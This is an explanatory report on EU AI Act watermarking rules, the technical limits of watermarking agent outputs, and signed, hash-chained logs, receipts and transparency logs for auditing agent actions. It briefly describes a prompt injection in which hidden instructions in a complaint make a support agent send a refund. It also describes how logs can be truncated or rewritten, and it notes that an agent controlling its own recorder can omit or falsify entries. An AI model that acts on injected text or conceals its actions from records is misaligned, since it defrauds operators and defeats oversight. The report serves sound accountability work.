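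The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, under a transitional rule that Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) identifies as a new paragraph of Article 111. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office has a narrower role, covering cases such as those where the same company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it.

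The duty falls on the system's provider, which isn't always the company that trained the model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an organisation that develops an interactive AI system in-house and puts it into service under its own name is a provider. The shop would probably be a provider if it built the support agent itself. It could rely on the model developer's watermark, but it would still be responsible for the result. This may explain why OpenAI can leave the choice to its API customers.

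### What the Commission's Guidelines exclude

The Commission issued the Guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duty began. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But national authorities will probably follow them, so for now they largely determine what providers have to mark.

Under point 63, if an agent's action produces text, images, audio or video that people can perceive, the provider must mark that content. The agent's other actions don't count as synthetic content. The Commission's examples of these are a web request, a browser action, and intermediate steps such as the model's reasoning.

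Point 68 excludes four kinds of output, whether or not an agent produced them:

- short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, such as single words, image captions and the labels on buttons;
- source code in any programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language, including SQL database queries, YAML, and configuration files in JSON;
- messages that one machine sends only to another and that software processes automatically, with no exposure to humans;
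- material used only inside closed industrial or product-development workflows, unless it is the system's final output.

The Commission's exclusion of source code can also cover comments in ordinary language if they form an integral part of the code. Anthropic expects its watermark to have the most freedom in a program's comments, so the exclusion can cover the part that would be easiest to mark.

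In the support agent's session, only the email clearly needs a mark. The patch is source code, and `rm -rf build/` is a short command in a scripting language. The refund call goes from one machine to another, and "approve" is a single word.

Some longer prose is also exempt. Point 87 covers certain business uses in which the output is strictly technical, only a limited and predefined group of professionals will read it, and safeguards keep it inside the organisation. If the support agent wrote a 1,000-word report on the checkout bug for the shop's three engineers, the shop might not have to mark it. The exemption would not cover the same report if it were sent to the customer.

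The Guidelines also list AI translations among the minor alterations that need no mark, though summaries do need one. An exclusion only removes the duty to mark, so Anthropic can still watermark translations, and it does so because Claude chooses every word.

### Why the law leaves out actions

The European Commission explains these exclusions by the purpose of Article 50(2), which is to help people tell AI-generated content from other content. The Commission is concerned about impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. It concludes that content falls outside the rule if people can't perceive it or aren't meant to interpret, verify or act on it.

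This is a sensible limit for a rule about deception, because an unmarked refund request sent to a payment server doesn't mislead anyone. Marking such requests would cost providers money and might occasionally change what an agent does, without benefiting the readers the rule protects.

An agent's action can do harm even if nobody reads it. If a customer hides instructions in her complaint and the shop's AI agent follows them and sends her 400 euros, she has defrauded the shop by deceiving its software. The shop will want to know which system sent the money and on whose instructions. Article 50(2) wasn't written to address that question, so its exclusions don't imply that nobody needs to trace an agent's actions.

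The argument from purpose also fits source code less well than it fits web requests, because people often read code and could be deceived about who wrote it. Colleagues review it before it goes live, teachers grade it, and employers may judge applicants by it. The Commission's definition still excludes anything intended for a computer to interpret, compile or execute, "regardless of whether it is composed of text characters".

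For messages between machines, by contrast, the exclusion depends on the audience, which an operator can change. Suppose the shop requires an employee to confirm every refund and shows her the agent's call on a screen. She now reads the call and acts on it, so it no longer fits the description of output without exposure to humans. The shop might instead argue that the call is a short sequence of symbols, but the Guidelines set no character limit for a short sequence. A log that an investigator opens months later raises a similar question, though the agent's output in it wasn't originally intended for a human reader.

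The purpose of the rule also limits what a mark may contain. The Commission writes in point 94 that marking concerns how content was made, not who created it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Claude's watermark therefore has no link to a user, an organisation or a conversation. A provider that wanted its watermark to identify the shop would have to justify that under EU data protection law, without relying on Article 50(2).

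### How code and agents left the scope

Seven months before the Guidelines, it was still unclear how the rules would treat these outputs. In *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025), the independent experts who led the drafting, asked for further technical advice. The code gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with Article 50. The experts asked how providers could feasibly mark software code and very short texts. They suggested a threshold as a possible answer for very short texts, which a mark might make much worse or less useful. They also asked whether their proposed measures suited agents or whether agents needed new ones.

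The final code of June 2026 has a threshold for short text. The drafters had asked how to mark source code, but the Commission's Guidelines placed source code and agents' actions outside the law's scope, so the law doesn't require anyone to mark them.

The Commission could have kept code within the scope and relied on the words "as far as this is technically feasible". Under points 81 to 83 of the Guidelines, providers need not use technology that doesn't exist yet, but they must keep adapting their methods as the state of the art advances. Every improvement in code watermarks would then have raised the standard that providers had to meet. Because the Commission put code outside the scope, even a perfect code watermark would create no new duty unless the Commission or a court changed the interpretation.

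The first draft also contained a measure that would have worked for predictable text. Bontcheva and colleagues proposed a "provenance certificate", a digitally signed document confirming that a particular AI system had produced a given text. A certificate doesn't need entropy, so it could cover a single word as easily as an essay, provided that someone keeps it with the text. The marking measures in the final code don't include it. The closest remaining measure is a signed copy of a detector's result, with a hash of the tested text and the time of the test. This prevents anyone from misquoting the result later but doesn't make the result more certain.

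### The 200-token threshold and optional logs

The final version of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires an imperceptible watermark in all AI-generated content except "very short text". Free-form text of more than 200 tokens still needs one, even though the watermark may be less reliable than in very long text. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), takes this to mean that text under 200 tokens needs no watermark.

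Free-form text, which people can copy and paste without a file around it, can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Text in a file format that supports metadata also needs a digitally signed label.

Detection doesn't become reliable at the legal threshold. The detector that Nemecek and colleagues used on SynthID-Text missed most prose passages of 200 tokens, so text just above the threshold must carry a mark that a detector may well miss. The support agent's email, at about 400 tokens, is well above the threshold. A chat reply of 150 tokens is below it, and an agent could send a customer dozens of those in a day.

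Bontcheva and colleagues loosen the rules on detectors for free-form text because text watermarks are weak. Providers normally have to offer a free detector to everyone who may come across the content. For free-form text, they may restrict it to verified experts, because the results could mislead other people. They may do this only until more reliable methods become the state of the art. The groups to whom Anthropic gives access are similar to those on the code's list of experts.

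Two other rules would help an investigator. A provider that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one still recognises older marks, which matters if a dispute begins years after the text was written. And by 2 February 2027, according to Freshfields, providers must make their watermark detectors interoperable. At present, someone who doesn't know which company's model wrote an email has to approach each provider separately. To comply, providers could use a standard interface that forwards each query to the right detector, a readable signpost in the content, a detector that several companies share, or something comparable.

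The code also covers logging, in which a provider stores its system's outputs, or data derived from them, so that it can later check whether a text came from that system. This would work for the refund call and the single word "approve", because the provider can match an exact copy without a hidden pattern. However, a match on a common string such as "approve" would show only that the system had produced that word at some point, unless the record also tied it to a particular action.

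The code's first draft required providers to use logging or a similar method "where necessary" to compensate for deficiencies in the other marks. In the final version, logging is an optional supplement, and a provider that relies on it alone doesn't comply. Bontcheva and colleagues cite privacy, security, scale and cost as reasons for caution. The logs may hold only output data, users must have control over what the provider stores and for how long, and the provider must delete the data once it has served its purpose. The code creates no general commitment to keep prompts or records of user interactions.

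Even if every provider kept such a log, it would be a poor record of an agent's conduct. It might show that a Claude model wrote a request for a 40-euro refund, but it would not contain the complaint that led to the request or the payment system's reply. The provider might also have deleted the entry before the accountant asked about it.

The drafters may revisit these choices. The AI Office commits to reviewing the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

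### Excluded by law or impossible to mark

The law excludes only some of the outputs that a watermark can't mark, and it also excludes some that a watermark could mark well. The exclusion and the technical limit coincide for `rm -rf build/`, for example, which is outside Article 50(2) and also has far too little entropy for a reliable mark.

A long program is the clearest example of text that the Commission excludes but a watermark can mark. At ten tokens per line, a 1,000-line program has 10,000 tokens, more than the roughly 8,000 that the *TextSeal* formula requires at a tenth of a bit per token. That is enough as long as nobody reformats the program or renames its variables. The 40-line patch, with 400 tokens, would fall far short. The Commission excludes both programs for the same reason, regardless of their length.

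An agent's reasoning is an even better candidate for watermarking. Before it acts, a model may write thousands of tokens of ordinary prose, with as much freedom of wording as in an essay. Point 63 excludes this text because it is an intermediate step. Plain-English messages between two agents are also excluded if no person sees them. A provider that kept either text could probably find its watermark there more easily than in the resulting tool call.

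The reverse case is a long factual answer. Suppose a customer asks the support agent for a list of all 27 EU countries with their capitals and the years they joined. The answer may exceed 200 tokens, and a person reads it, so the provider has to mark it. But the facts determine almost every token, so the provider has to rely on the qualifier "as far as this is technically feasible".

Anthropic marks text at the level of the model, so its watermark also covers much of the excluded material, including programs from Claude Code. OpenAI's watermark extends to Codex. These marks may help an investigator, but Article 50(2) doesn't require them. If a watermark broke programs or changed tool calls, a provider could switch it off for those outputs and still comply. The rules that require a provider to offer a detector and keep old marks readable presumably don't protect these marks either, since they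 support a duty that doesn't extend to code. A software company that wanted to trace its patches by watermark would depend on a practice that its supplier is free to change.

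## Which agent actions fall outside watermarking

The EU rules classify outputs mainly by who reads them. Whether a watermark can trace an action depends instead on how much choice the model had, whether its exact words survive, how the operator configured it, and whether it applies a watermark at all. A problem with any one of these is enough to make the action untraceable by watermark.

### Four reasons an action carries no usable mark

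The most basic obstacle is that the agent may have too little choice in what it outputs. Reliable detection takes about 20 bits of entropy, and an output that the task dictates has close to none.

An action can also reach an outsider without the tokens that produced it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SchemaFill*, describe a tool call as a contract that software can parse, check, route to the right tool and execute without interpreting it again. A bank then receives a payment of 40 euros, a website registers a click, or a database row changes. In an example from *AgentMark*, a model writes "Alice bookmarked a post with the tag #TravelInspiration", but the platform records only the bookmark and the tag.

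The lost text is often where the model's word choice was least constrained. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training agents, found that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, and more after search results than after Python output. The model uses those tokens to reason about what to do next, and most commercial agent platforms hide that reasoning from users.

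Restrictive settings can remove the random choice of tokens that many watermarks use. For example, an operator may set the software to always pick the most likely token, or require the output to follow a schema.

Finally, the model may not apply a watermark at all. Anyone who runs a model from downloaded weights can leave the watermark out, and OpenAI's API customers have to opt in to watermarking. According to Search Engine Journal, Google says SynthID marks text from the Gemini app and web experience. It is unclear from this whether SynthID also covers agents that other companies build on Gemini.

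How much choice the model has between tokens, and how many of those tokens are lost, depend mostly on the kind of output. Whoever runs the agent chooses the model and its settings, so an intruder who wants to avoid detection can pick a model that doesn't watermark its text, and even 1,000 pages written with it would carry no watermark.

### How much choice researchers have measured

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on function calls. It tested eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The average token had a probability of 0.97 in function calls, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions. Most tokens in a function call were nearly certain, and typically fewer than five were uncertain. Sampled repeatedly, the models produced outputs with an average of 3.4 distinct meanings per function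 call and 6.4 per ordinary question.

An example shows roughly what these probabilities mean in bits of entropy. Suppose a call has 40 tokens: 36 are certain, and four have a probability of 70%, with one alternative each. The average probability is 0.97, and the call has about 3.5 bits. Only 16 different calls are possible, so at a false-positive rate of one in a million, no detector could catch more than 16 in a million of them. Under the *TextSeal* formula, a detector would need to pool about 260 such calls, or 26 if it could skip the certain tokens. Both estimates assume that the calls don't keep repeating the same choice.

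A watermark can't use all of that choice. Ye and colleagues found that the runner-up token either meant the same thing, such as a single quotation mark instead of a double one, or was much less likely. Software that parses the call discards the difference between quotation marks. Other alternatives change what the call does. In one example, a model searching for Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss* was unsure in only a few places, and in one of them it added the argument `year=1882`, which the correct answer didn't contain.

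Given one correct call and one incorrect call, the model had assigned the incorrect one a lower probability about 76% of the time, which is often enough to predict errors. When Ye and colleagues rejected the 30% of calls that looked least certain, accuracy on one of the harder task sets rose from 79% to 86%. An operator who took this sensible precaution would block many of the calls with the most entropy, leaving even less room for a watermark in the rest.

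Research on speeding up tool calls gives indirect evidence of the same predictability. *ToolSpec* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a call into fixed scaffolding, names from a known list, and values that depend on the request. Its software guesses upcoming tokens from the schema and earlier calls, and the model checks the guesses. In the main tests, this method produced 4.0 to 5.8 tokens per step instead of one.

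The figures available for structured files are cruder. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports that gzip compressed two JSON datasets to 4.9% and 6.8% of their original size, and source code to between 9.2% and 24.8%. These figures reflect repetition across a whole dataset rather than a model's uncertainty when it writes one file. *SSG* (2026), a paper on green-list watermarks, also lists JSON, SQL and HTML as typical low-entropy outputs, though this is a classification rather than a measurement.

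*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) directly measured entropy in programs that two models wrote for graphics processors. For CUDA, a widely used language, the mean entropy per token was 0.058 with gpt-oss-120b and 0.101 with Qwen3-Coder-Next. For TVM IR, which is rarer in public code, the values were 0.099 and 0.160. If these values use natural logarithms, the *TextSeal* formula requires between 1,500 and 11,400 tokens to detect a watermark, or about 150 to 1,140 lines at ten tokens per line.

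A model may use only a few of the options that a programmer would consider valid. In the same work, models could set performance parameters such as block size to many values, but three values accounted for up to 78% of the programs. Changing the temperature or the input size did not prevent this.

Reasoning text has much more room for a watermark. In a sample of a million tokens, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that the 80th percentile of token entropy was 0.672, or nearly one bit if the logarithms are natural. Even if the 80% of tokens below that had no entropy, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would contain about 190 bits. Fragments of source code were among the most predictable parts.

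Entropy per token is an imperfect guide to how well a watermark can be detected. *WaterMod* (2025) measured lower entropy in code and mathematical solutions than in news text. SynthID-Text's AUROC was 0.94 on news and 0.67 on code, as the lower entropy would suggest, but 0.98 on mathematics. Some other watermarks scored far below 0.5, the level expected by chance, so the results probably reflect differences between human and model writing as well as the watermark.

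Le and colleagues add that entropy measured along a single answer can miss choices the model had earlier in the answer. The summed token entropies match the entropy of the whole output only when averaged over enough random samples. Ye and colleagues' count of distinct calls is less prone to this problem because it compares complete outputs.

### What decoding settings remove

Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens even likelier. Suppose a model gives one token 90% and another 10%. The entropy at that position is 0.47 bits at temperature 1, 0.095 bits at 0.5 and 0.008 bits at 0.3. The length needed to detect a watermark grows with the inverse square of the entropy, so a text made up of such positions would have to be about 24 times as long at temperature 0.5 as at 1. At temperature zero no random choice remains, so only a green list still works among the schemes described earlier.

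Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens altogether. With top_k, the software keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. With top_p at 0.95, it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95%. A token with a probability of 97%, the average in Ye and colleagues' function calls, would then be the only one left.

The temperature, top_p and top_k settings affect deployed watermarks. By December 2026, Anthropic's warning about changing them applied to six older Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

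Before each token is drawn, software enforcing a schema rules out every token that would break the required format. This may remove less choice than it seems to, because the models Xia and colleagues tested already followed the format in 93% to 100% of cases. The main choices lost are probably spacing and field order, which a provider might otherwise have used for a watermark.

When a schema allows only one continuation, some software inserts it without computing the model's probabilities at those positions. Zhang and Arora (2026) tested such a method in *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* on character profiles in JSON with eleven fixed field names. The model generated only the ten values, five of which were free text.

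Their experiments also show that a model can divide the same text into tokens in different ways, even when the schema fixes the characters. Three spaces, for example, might be one token or three. Without the new method, the models used 31% to 38% more tokens to write text of almost the same length. A detector that receives only the finished text can't recover the model's division. It has to divide the text again, normally in the standard way, and may test tokens that the model never sampled.

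### Verdicts by type of output

The table assumes the model has a watermark, since otherwise none of its outputs could carry one. An "outside observer" sees the result of an action but has no access to the operator's records. "Only in bulk" means one output holds too little evidence, but a detector might combine many if someone kept their exact text. An asterisk means the verdict rests at least partly on inference rather than on a detection test of that kind of output.

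| Output | Room for choice | What an outside observer sees | Reasons against a mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prose | Hundreds of free word choices | The full text | None | Markable |
| Long program | Small per token, but large in total | Source code, or only the running program | Lost tokens if compiled or reformatted | Markable while the original source survives* |
| Short patch | Small in total | Source code, if published | Too little choice; lost tokens if reformatted | Only in bulk* |
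| Code comments | Free wording, but usually brief | The comments, if nobody has removed them | Too little choice in a short comment | Only in bulk* |
| Configuration file | A few values, some names and layout | The file, or only the system's behaviour | Too little choice; lost tokens; settings | Only in bulk* |
| Database query | Some names, ordering and layout | Usually the result, not the query | Too little choice; lost tokens | Only in bulk* |
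| Function call with fixed arguments | None or almost none | The effect, such as a payment | Too little choice; lost tokens; settings | Not markable* |
| Function call with a free-text field | Depends on the length of the field | The text, if the tool delivers it | Too little choice if short; settings | Markable if the text is long, otherwise only in bulk* |
| Shell command | A few options and spellings | The effect | Too little choice; lost tokens | Only in bulk* |
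| Click or keystroke | Almost none | The effect, such as a new page | Too little choice; lost tokens | Not markable* |
| Yes-or-no approval | At most one bit | The decision or its effect | Too little choice; settings | Not markable* |
| Message between agents | As much as in prose, if written in sentences | Usually nothing | Lost tokens | Markable if long and someone keeps it* |

Only the first conclusion rests fully on detection tests. For short patches, experiments have shown that detectors miss many individual programs, but the idea that pooling patches would help comes from theory. Proofs show that a function call with only one possible form cannot carry a mark without changing the output. Calls with fixed arguments usually come close to that case, but this is an inference.

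The case against watermarking is stronger for approvals than for shell commands, even though a large enough set of uncertain approvals would contain some evidence of a watermark. The only choice in an approval is the decision itself, so a watermark would have to influence that decision, which no provider should accept. Release requests may also look alike, and a fixed key could then push the agent towards the same answer every time.

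A click has slightly more room for a watermark than the table shows, because the agent can also choose where on the button to click. A button 100 pixels wide and 30 high has 3,000 possible click positions, which would give 11.6 bits if the agent chose each equally often. But an agent would probably aim near the centre, and many websites record only that someone pressed the button.

These conclusions apply to watermarks in text. A watermark can also be spread over an agent's whole trajectory, using the choice or order of actions. Like a text watermark, it needs many decisions in which the agent has more than one acceptable option, and a reliable record of those decisions.

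### The five outputs of the support session

The measurements allow rough estimates for the shop's support agent. The email estimate uses about one bit per word. The patch estimate uses the range for graphics code, although the range for Python may differ.

| Output | Length in tokens | Estimated choice | Possible harm from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 400 | 300 bits | A misleading explanation |
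| Patch | 400 | 33–92 bits | The checkout overcharges more customers |
| Refund call | 40 | 0–4 bits | The shop pays the wrong person or amount |
| `rm -rf build/` | 5 | Up to 3 bits | The shop loses files permanently |
| "approve" | 1 | Up to 1 bit | Faulty code goes live |

A good detector could find a watermark in the email unless someone has rewritten it heavily. The patch has more than 20 bits, but under the *TextSeal* formula its expected score would be only about 0.7 to 2.1 standard deviations above chance. The usual threshold is four, so the shop would need to pool several patches.

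A watermark can't mark the refund call, because the shop's developers and the complaint determine its contents and the payment system discards its layout.

A single deletion command or approval contains too few bits to serve as evidence of a watermark. A long shell history might help, but only if every command in it came from the agent and was recorded exactly.

Ye and colleagues name money transfers and data deletion as examples of function calls with irreversible effects. A larger transfer or a more damaging deletion is no easier to trace. A refund of 40,000 euros has three more digits than a refund of 40, but if the complaint determines the amount, those digits give the model no extra choices in which to embed a watermark. The command that deletes an empty folder can be identical to the one that deletes the only copy of a company's files. By contrast, adding two harmless paragraphs to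 the email would make its watermark easier to detect.

### Borderline cases

The agent probably sends the email as a tool call, with the 300 words in a field called `body`. Whether a call can be watermarked therefore depends on how much free text it contains. In a refund call, a field for a 12-word reason might add about 12 bits, which is still too few for a watermark. A field with several hundred words can be watermarked like an ordinary letter, provided the tool delivers the text unchanged.

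Zhang and Arora's results also suggest that free-text fields have more room for a watermark than fields with a fixed list of options. Their method changed how the forced parts of the JSON were split into tokens, which influenced the values that followed. The model still produced the same value in 85% to 96% of the fixed-list fields, but in only 50% to 74% of the free-text fields.

Sending text through a tool call can slightly damage the watermark. In JSON, a line break inside a text field is written as a backslash followed by the letter n, which the mail program converts to a real line break. The tokens around it may therefore differ from those the model wrote. As with a renamed variable, each change can disturb up to five scores, so eight line breaks could disturb up to 40 of the email's 400 scores. An investigator who knew the format could restore the original characters before running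 the test.

Shell commands can contain prose too. A developer's agent might save its changes with a command that includes a 200-word description of them. The rest of the command is mostly forced, but the description could carry evidence if the code repository keeps it.

Code comments help watermarking less than their free wording suggests. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues, 2025) treats an accurate comment as a small task description for the code below it. Once the model has written "charge for express delivery only if the customer selected it", fewer versions of the next line remain likely. Some of the model's choice may therefore move from the code into the comment. If someone later strips the comments, the more predictable code is left.

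A 1,000-line program may be long enough to carry a watermark but lose it when compiled. The compiler discards comments and layout, usually discards the names of local variables, and can turn differently written source files into the same machine instructions. Text that the program displays, such as error messages, normally survives. Several hundred words of it might keep a detectable watermark, but most of the original evidence would be gone.

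The damage from an automatic formatter is less obvious, but nobody can recover the model's original spacing from the formatted code. Unless the team saves the agent's version before the formatter runs, the repository may never contain the watermarked version.

A provider that stored the agent's reasoning next to each tool call could test the reasoning for a watermark and link the result to the refund. But it would then already have a record of the refund call, so the watermark would add little unless someone doubted where the reasoning came from.

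## Signed logs of agent actions

A digital signature lets an investigator check whether someone has changed a stored record of an agent's action, so the record can be evidence without a watermark. Signatures work on outputs of any length because they are added alongside the message and don't depend on varying its wording.

### Signing a single word

A signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with a message to compute a signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature belongs to that message, and the check fails if a single character changes. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes the check without the private key, so false positives are not a practical concern.

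Ed25519, the signature method in most of the 2026 proposals for agent logs, produces a 64-byte signature for a message of any length. A signature on the support agent's "approve" is therefore as strong as one on the 300-word email.

One drawback is that anyone can remove the signature. If the customer pastes the shop's email into a complaint form, the text keeps its watermark but loses the signature unless she copies that too. A signature on the word "approve" alone would also be valid for any other approval, so someone could reuse it. The agent's software therefore has to sign a record that also states what the agent was responding to and where in the session the word appeared.

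### How a refund call enters the log

Msebenzi (2026), in *The evidence.\* Family*, specifies a format for such records. With it, the shop's software would log the refund call roughly as follows:

1. It rewrites the call's arguments in one exact form, with the field names in a fixed order and no optional spaces: `{"amount":40,"currency":"EUR","order_id":"10472"}`.
2. It hashes this text and puts the hash in a record, together with the tool's name, the outcome, the time, the session and the entry's position. The record also contains the hash of the previous record.
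3. It signs the record with the private key.
4. It appends the record and the signature to the log. The next record will contain this one's hash, so the entries form a chain.
5. From time to time, it sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor or a public log. Msebenzi leaves this step to the operator.

The exact form matters because reordering the fields would give an unrelated hash. Msebenzi also rejects input with a repeated field name. If a call contained two amounts, one program might read the first and another the second, and each would hash a different refund without raising an error.

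Rewriting the call removes the model's spacing and field order, so an organization that wanted to test for a watermark later would also have to keep the original text.

### Altered, missing and cut-off entries

Suppose the log has five entries, for the email, the patch, the refund, the deletion and the approval, in that order. An intruder without the signing key wants to hide something.

If the intruder changes the refund in the stored arguments from 40 euros to 400, the arguments no longer match the hash in the third record. If the intruder replaces that hash too, the third record's signature fails, and the record no longer matches the hash of it in the fourth record.

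If the intruder deletes the refund entry, the deletion record points to a hash that no remaining record has, and the position numbers jump.

Cutting off the last two entries leaves no such break, because the first three still form a valid chain. The records of the deletion and the approval are gone. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which describes a design for agents that work across organisations, reports the same result in a short test. Its checks detected changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments, but did not detect when entries were deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

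Msebenzi's remedy is a "checkpoint", a separately signed statement of the number of records and the hash of the last one. But checkpoints are optional, and a verifier checks one only if it is there. The intruder could delete the checkpoint along with the final entries, and an investigator would notice the deletion only if they knew to expect a checkpoint.

The shop itself holds the signing key, so it could change the refund, recompute every later hash and sign all the records again. The new log would pass every internal check, and only a hash that an outsider had kept from the original log would reveal the change.

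| Change to the log | By someone without the key, no outside hash | By the key holder, no outside hash | By the key holder, after an outsider received the hash of entry 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund altered | Detectable | Undetectable | Detectable |
| Refund entry deleted | Detectable | Undetectable | Detectable |
| Last two entries cut off | Undetectable | Undetectable | Detectable |
| Refund never recorded | Undetectable | Undetectable | Undetectable |

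The more often the shop lodges a hash, the less of its log it can still rewrite. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lodges one combined hash per batch of events. With batches of 100, an intruder who took over the machine after event 250 could rewrite the log only from event 201 onwards. In tests on synthetic logs, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to show two different histories, with no false alarms.

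### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the record. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) notes that the signature doesn't prove the key was authorised for the operator or the action in the record, and leaves that check to whoever examines it.

A signature also doesn't prove that a model produced the action. An employee with access to the logging software could enter a refund that the agent never requested, and the signature would still be valid. Msebenzi states that no claim about the model, prompt or software can be derived from a record in his format. Showing which software held the key requires attestation, a separate kind of evidence.

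A signature also doesn't prove that the tool did anything. The agent may have sent the refund request just before the payment system went down. Mih therefore separates an attempt from a confirmed effect. Rampalli (2026) explains in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* that a record may call an effect "confirmed" only if it includes a hash of the response that the agent's software observed. This stops an honest shop from mistaking an attempted refund for a completed one, but a dishonest shop could still invent a response and hash that.

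The time in a record comes from the signer's own clock, so it is weak evidence of when the refund happened. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, point out that a signer could also disown a record later by claiming someone had stolen the key. To rebut that claim, an investigator needs independent evidence of when the record was signed.

The most serious gap is omission. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent in control of its own recording can leave entries out or falsify them. Rampalli makes the general point that a tamper-evident log isn't necessarily an honest one. Msebenzi requires software to record actions that failed, timed out or were blocked as well as successful ones, because a log of successes alone can't show that a safeguard ever stopped anything. But this is only a rule for developers, and if the shop's recorder skips the refund,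 every remaining entry can still be valid.

### Receipts from the service that acted

The payment provider also knows about the refund, and it has less reason to hide it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service an agent calls should sign a receipt with its own key. In his protocol, Sello, the refund would go like this:

1. The agent presents a signed access token, which contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner, here the shop. The agent can't substitute another key without invalidating the token.
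2. The payment provider checks the token and handles the request.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log.
5. The owner finds the receipt by searching for the token's hash.

If the public log has a receipt for a refund but the agent's log has no matching entry, the agent's log is incomplete. This check would help most if the shop had hired a contractor to run its agent, because the contractor could not forge the provider's signature or remove the published receipt.

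Figuera also considers what happens if someone steals a service's signing key. The thief could write a false receipt and date it before the theft. To decide whether the key was still valid, Sello therefore uses the time the public log received the receipt, not the time written inside it.

The protocol depends on services issuing receipts, and Figuera concedes that none currently has a reason to do so. A service could also collude with the operator, so he assumes that at least one service an agent calls is honest.

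An agent that calls no outside service leaves no receipts. In the support session, the payment provider could sign for the refund, and a mail company could perhaps sign for the email. But the shop's own server ran `rm -rf build/` and its own release system received "approve", so no independent party could sign for either.

A receipt is also tied to a credential, so it doesn't prove that an AI made the request. If an intruder stole the agent's token and requested a refund by hand, the payment provider would issue the same kind of receipt as it does for the agent.

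### Moving the recorder away from the agent

For actions inside the shop's own systems, the next best protection is a recorder on a machine the agent can't access, so that a prompt injection can't make the agent delete the log.

Figuera describes three places to keep the signing key in Pipelock, a commercial product. The weakest is inside the agent's own process. A separate program run by the operator is better, because a hijacked agent can't use the key. An independent third party would be better still, but as of May 2026 Pipelock offered only the operator's version and listed the third-party one as planned. The operator's version protects a shop from its own agent, but customers still have to trust the shop, because it controls the key.

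*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's system, the agent and the outside service each keep records, linked by a shared identifier. In its example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and receives a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, after the request has passed through the traveller's own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. With three sets of records, an auditor could find where the requirement for a cheap flight was lost. The design also stores the records outside the agent, because an agent's own records of its actions aren't enough to convince a third party.

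Separate records can also show how many log entries are missing. *Mandato* (2026), a design that sends an agent's tool calls through a checking program, includes a plan to count the calls that tools received and check how many have a log entry. If the payment provider received 1,000 refund requests and the log had 997, three would be missing. The count would run while parts of the system restart or fail, and any result below the 100% target would be a defect.

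The count covers only calls that reach a cooperating tool. If the shop gave its agent an ordinary command line with stored passwords, the agent could contact other systems directly, and those calls would bypass the checking program and be missing from its log. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder protects the events that reach it and that they do not attempt to guarantee a complete log.

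### Public append-only logs

An operator with full control of its records can also keep two conflicting logs. It might show the tax office a session with one refund and the accountant a session with none. Each version would be signed and internally consistent, so someone who saw only one would notice nothing wrong. Msebenzi calls this equivocation and recommends an outside log to operators who want to rule it out.

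A transparency log is a public list that anyone can check. Its operator can add entries but not change or remove them. Software builds a Merkle tree by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until one hash, the root, represents the whole list. To show that an entry belongs to a list of about a million, the log supplies 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, which anyone can combine with the entry to recompute the root. Independent witnesses can also sign the root so that the operator can't show different lists to different people.

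The shop can submit only a hash of each record, so it doesn't have to publish its customers' complaints. The hash makes later changes to the record detectable without revealing its contents. Someone must still keep the original records, because no one can reconstruct the details of a refund from its hash.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared several outside parties for this job. They consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and say that two companies that have agreed on an auditor in advance can use a transparency log or a timestamping service. They recommend a public blockchain when the disputing parties never agreed on anyone to trust. In their test, recording a root for every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

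All of these establish what the shop recorded and when, but if the shop records a false refund, the public log preserves that entry just as it would a true one.

### The proposals at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its author renews it. The 2026 proposals for agent records are individual drafts, meaning no IETF working group has adopted them.

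| Proposal | Latest version | What a record contains | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable agent conversations, Birkholz and colleagues | August 2026 | The whole session: prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results | The recorder can leave something out before signing |
| AIVS, Stone (2026), in *AIVS* | March 2026 | Each action's tool, inputs, outputs, cost and time | The hash doesn't cover inputs or outputs |
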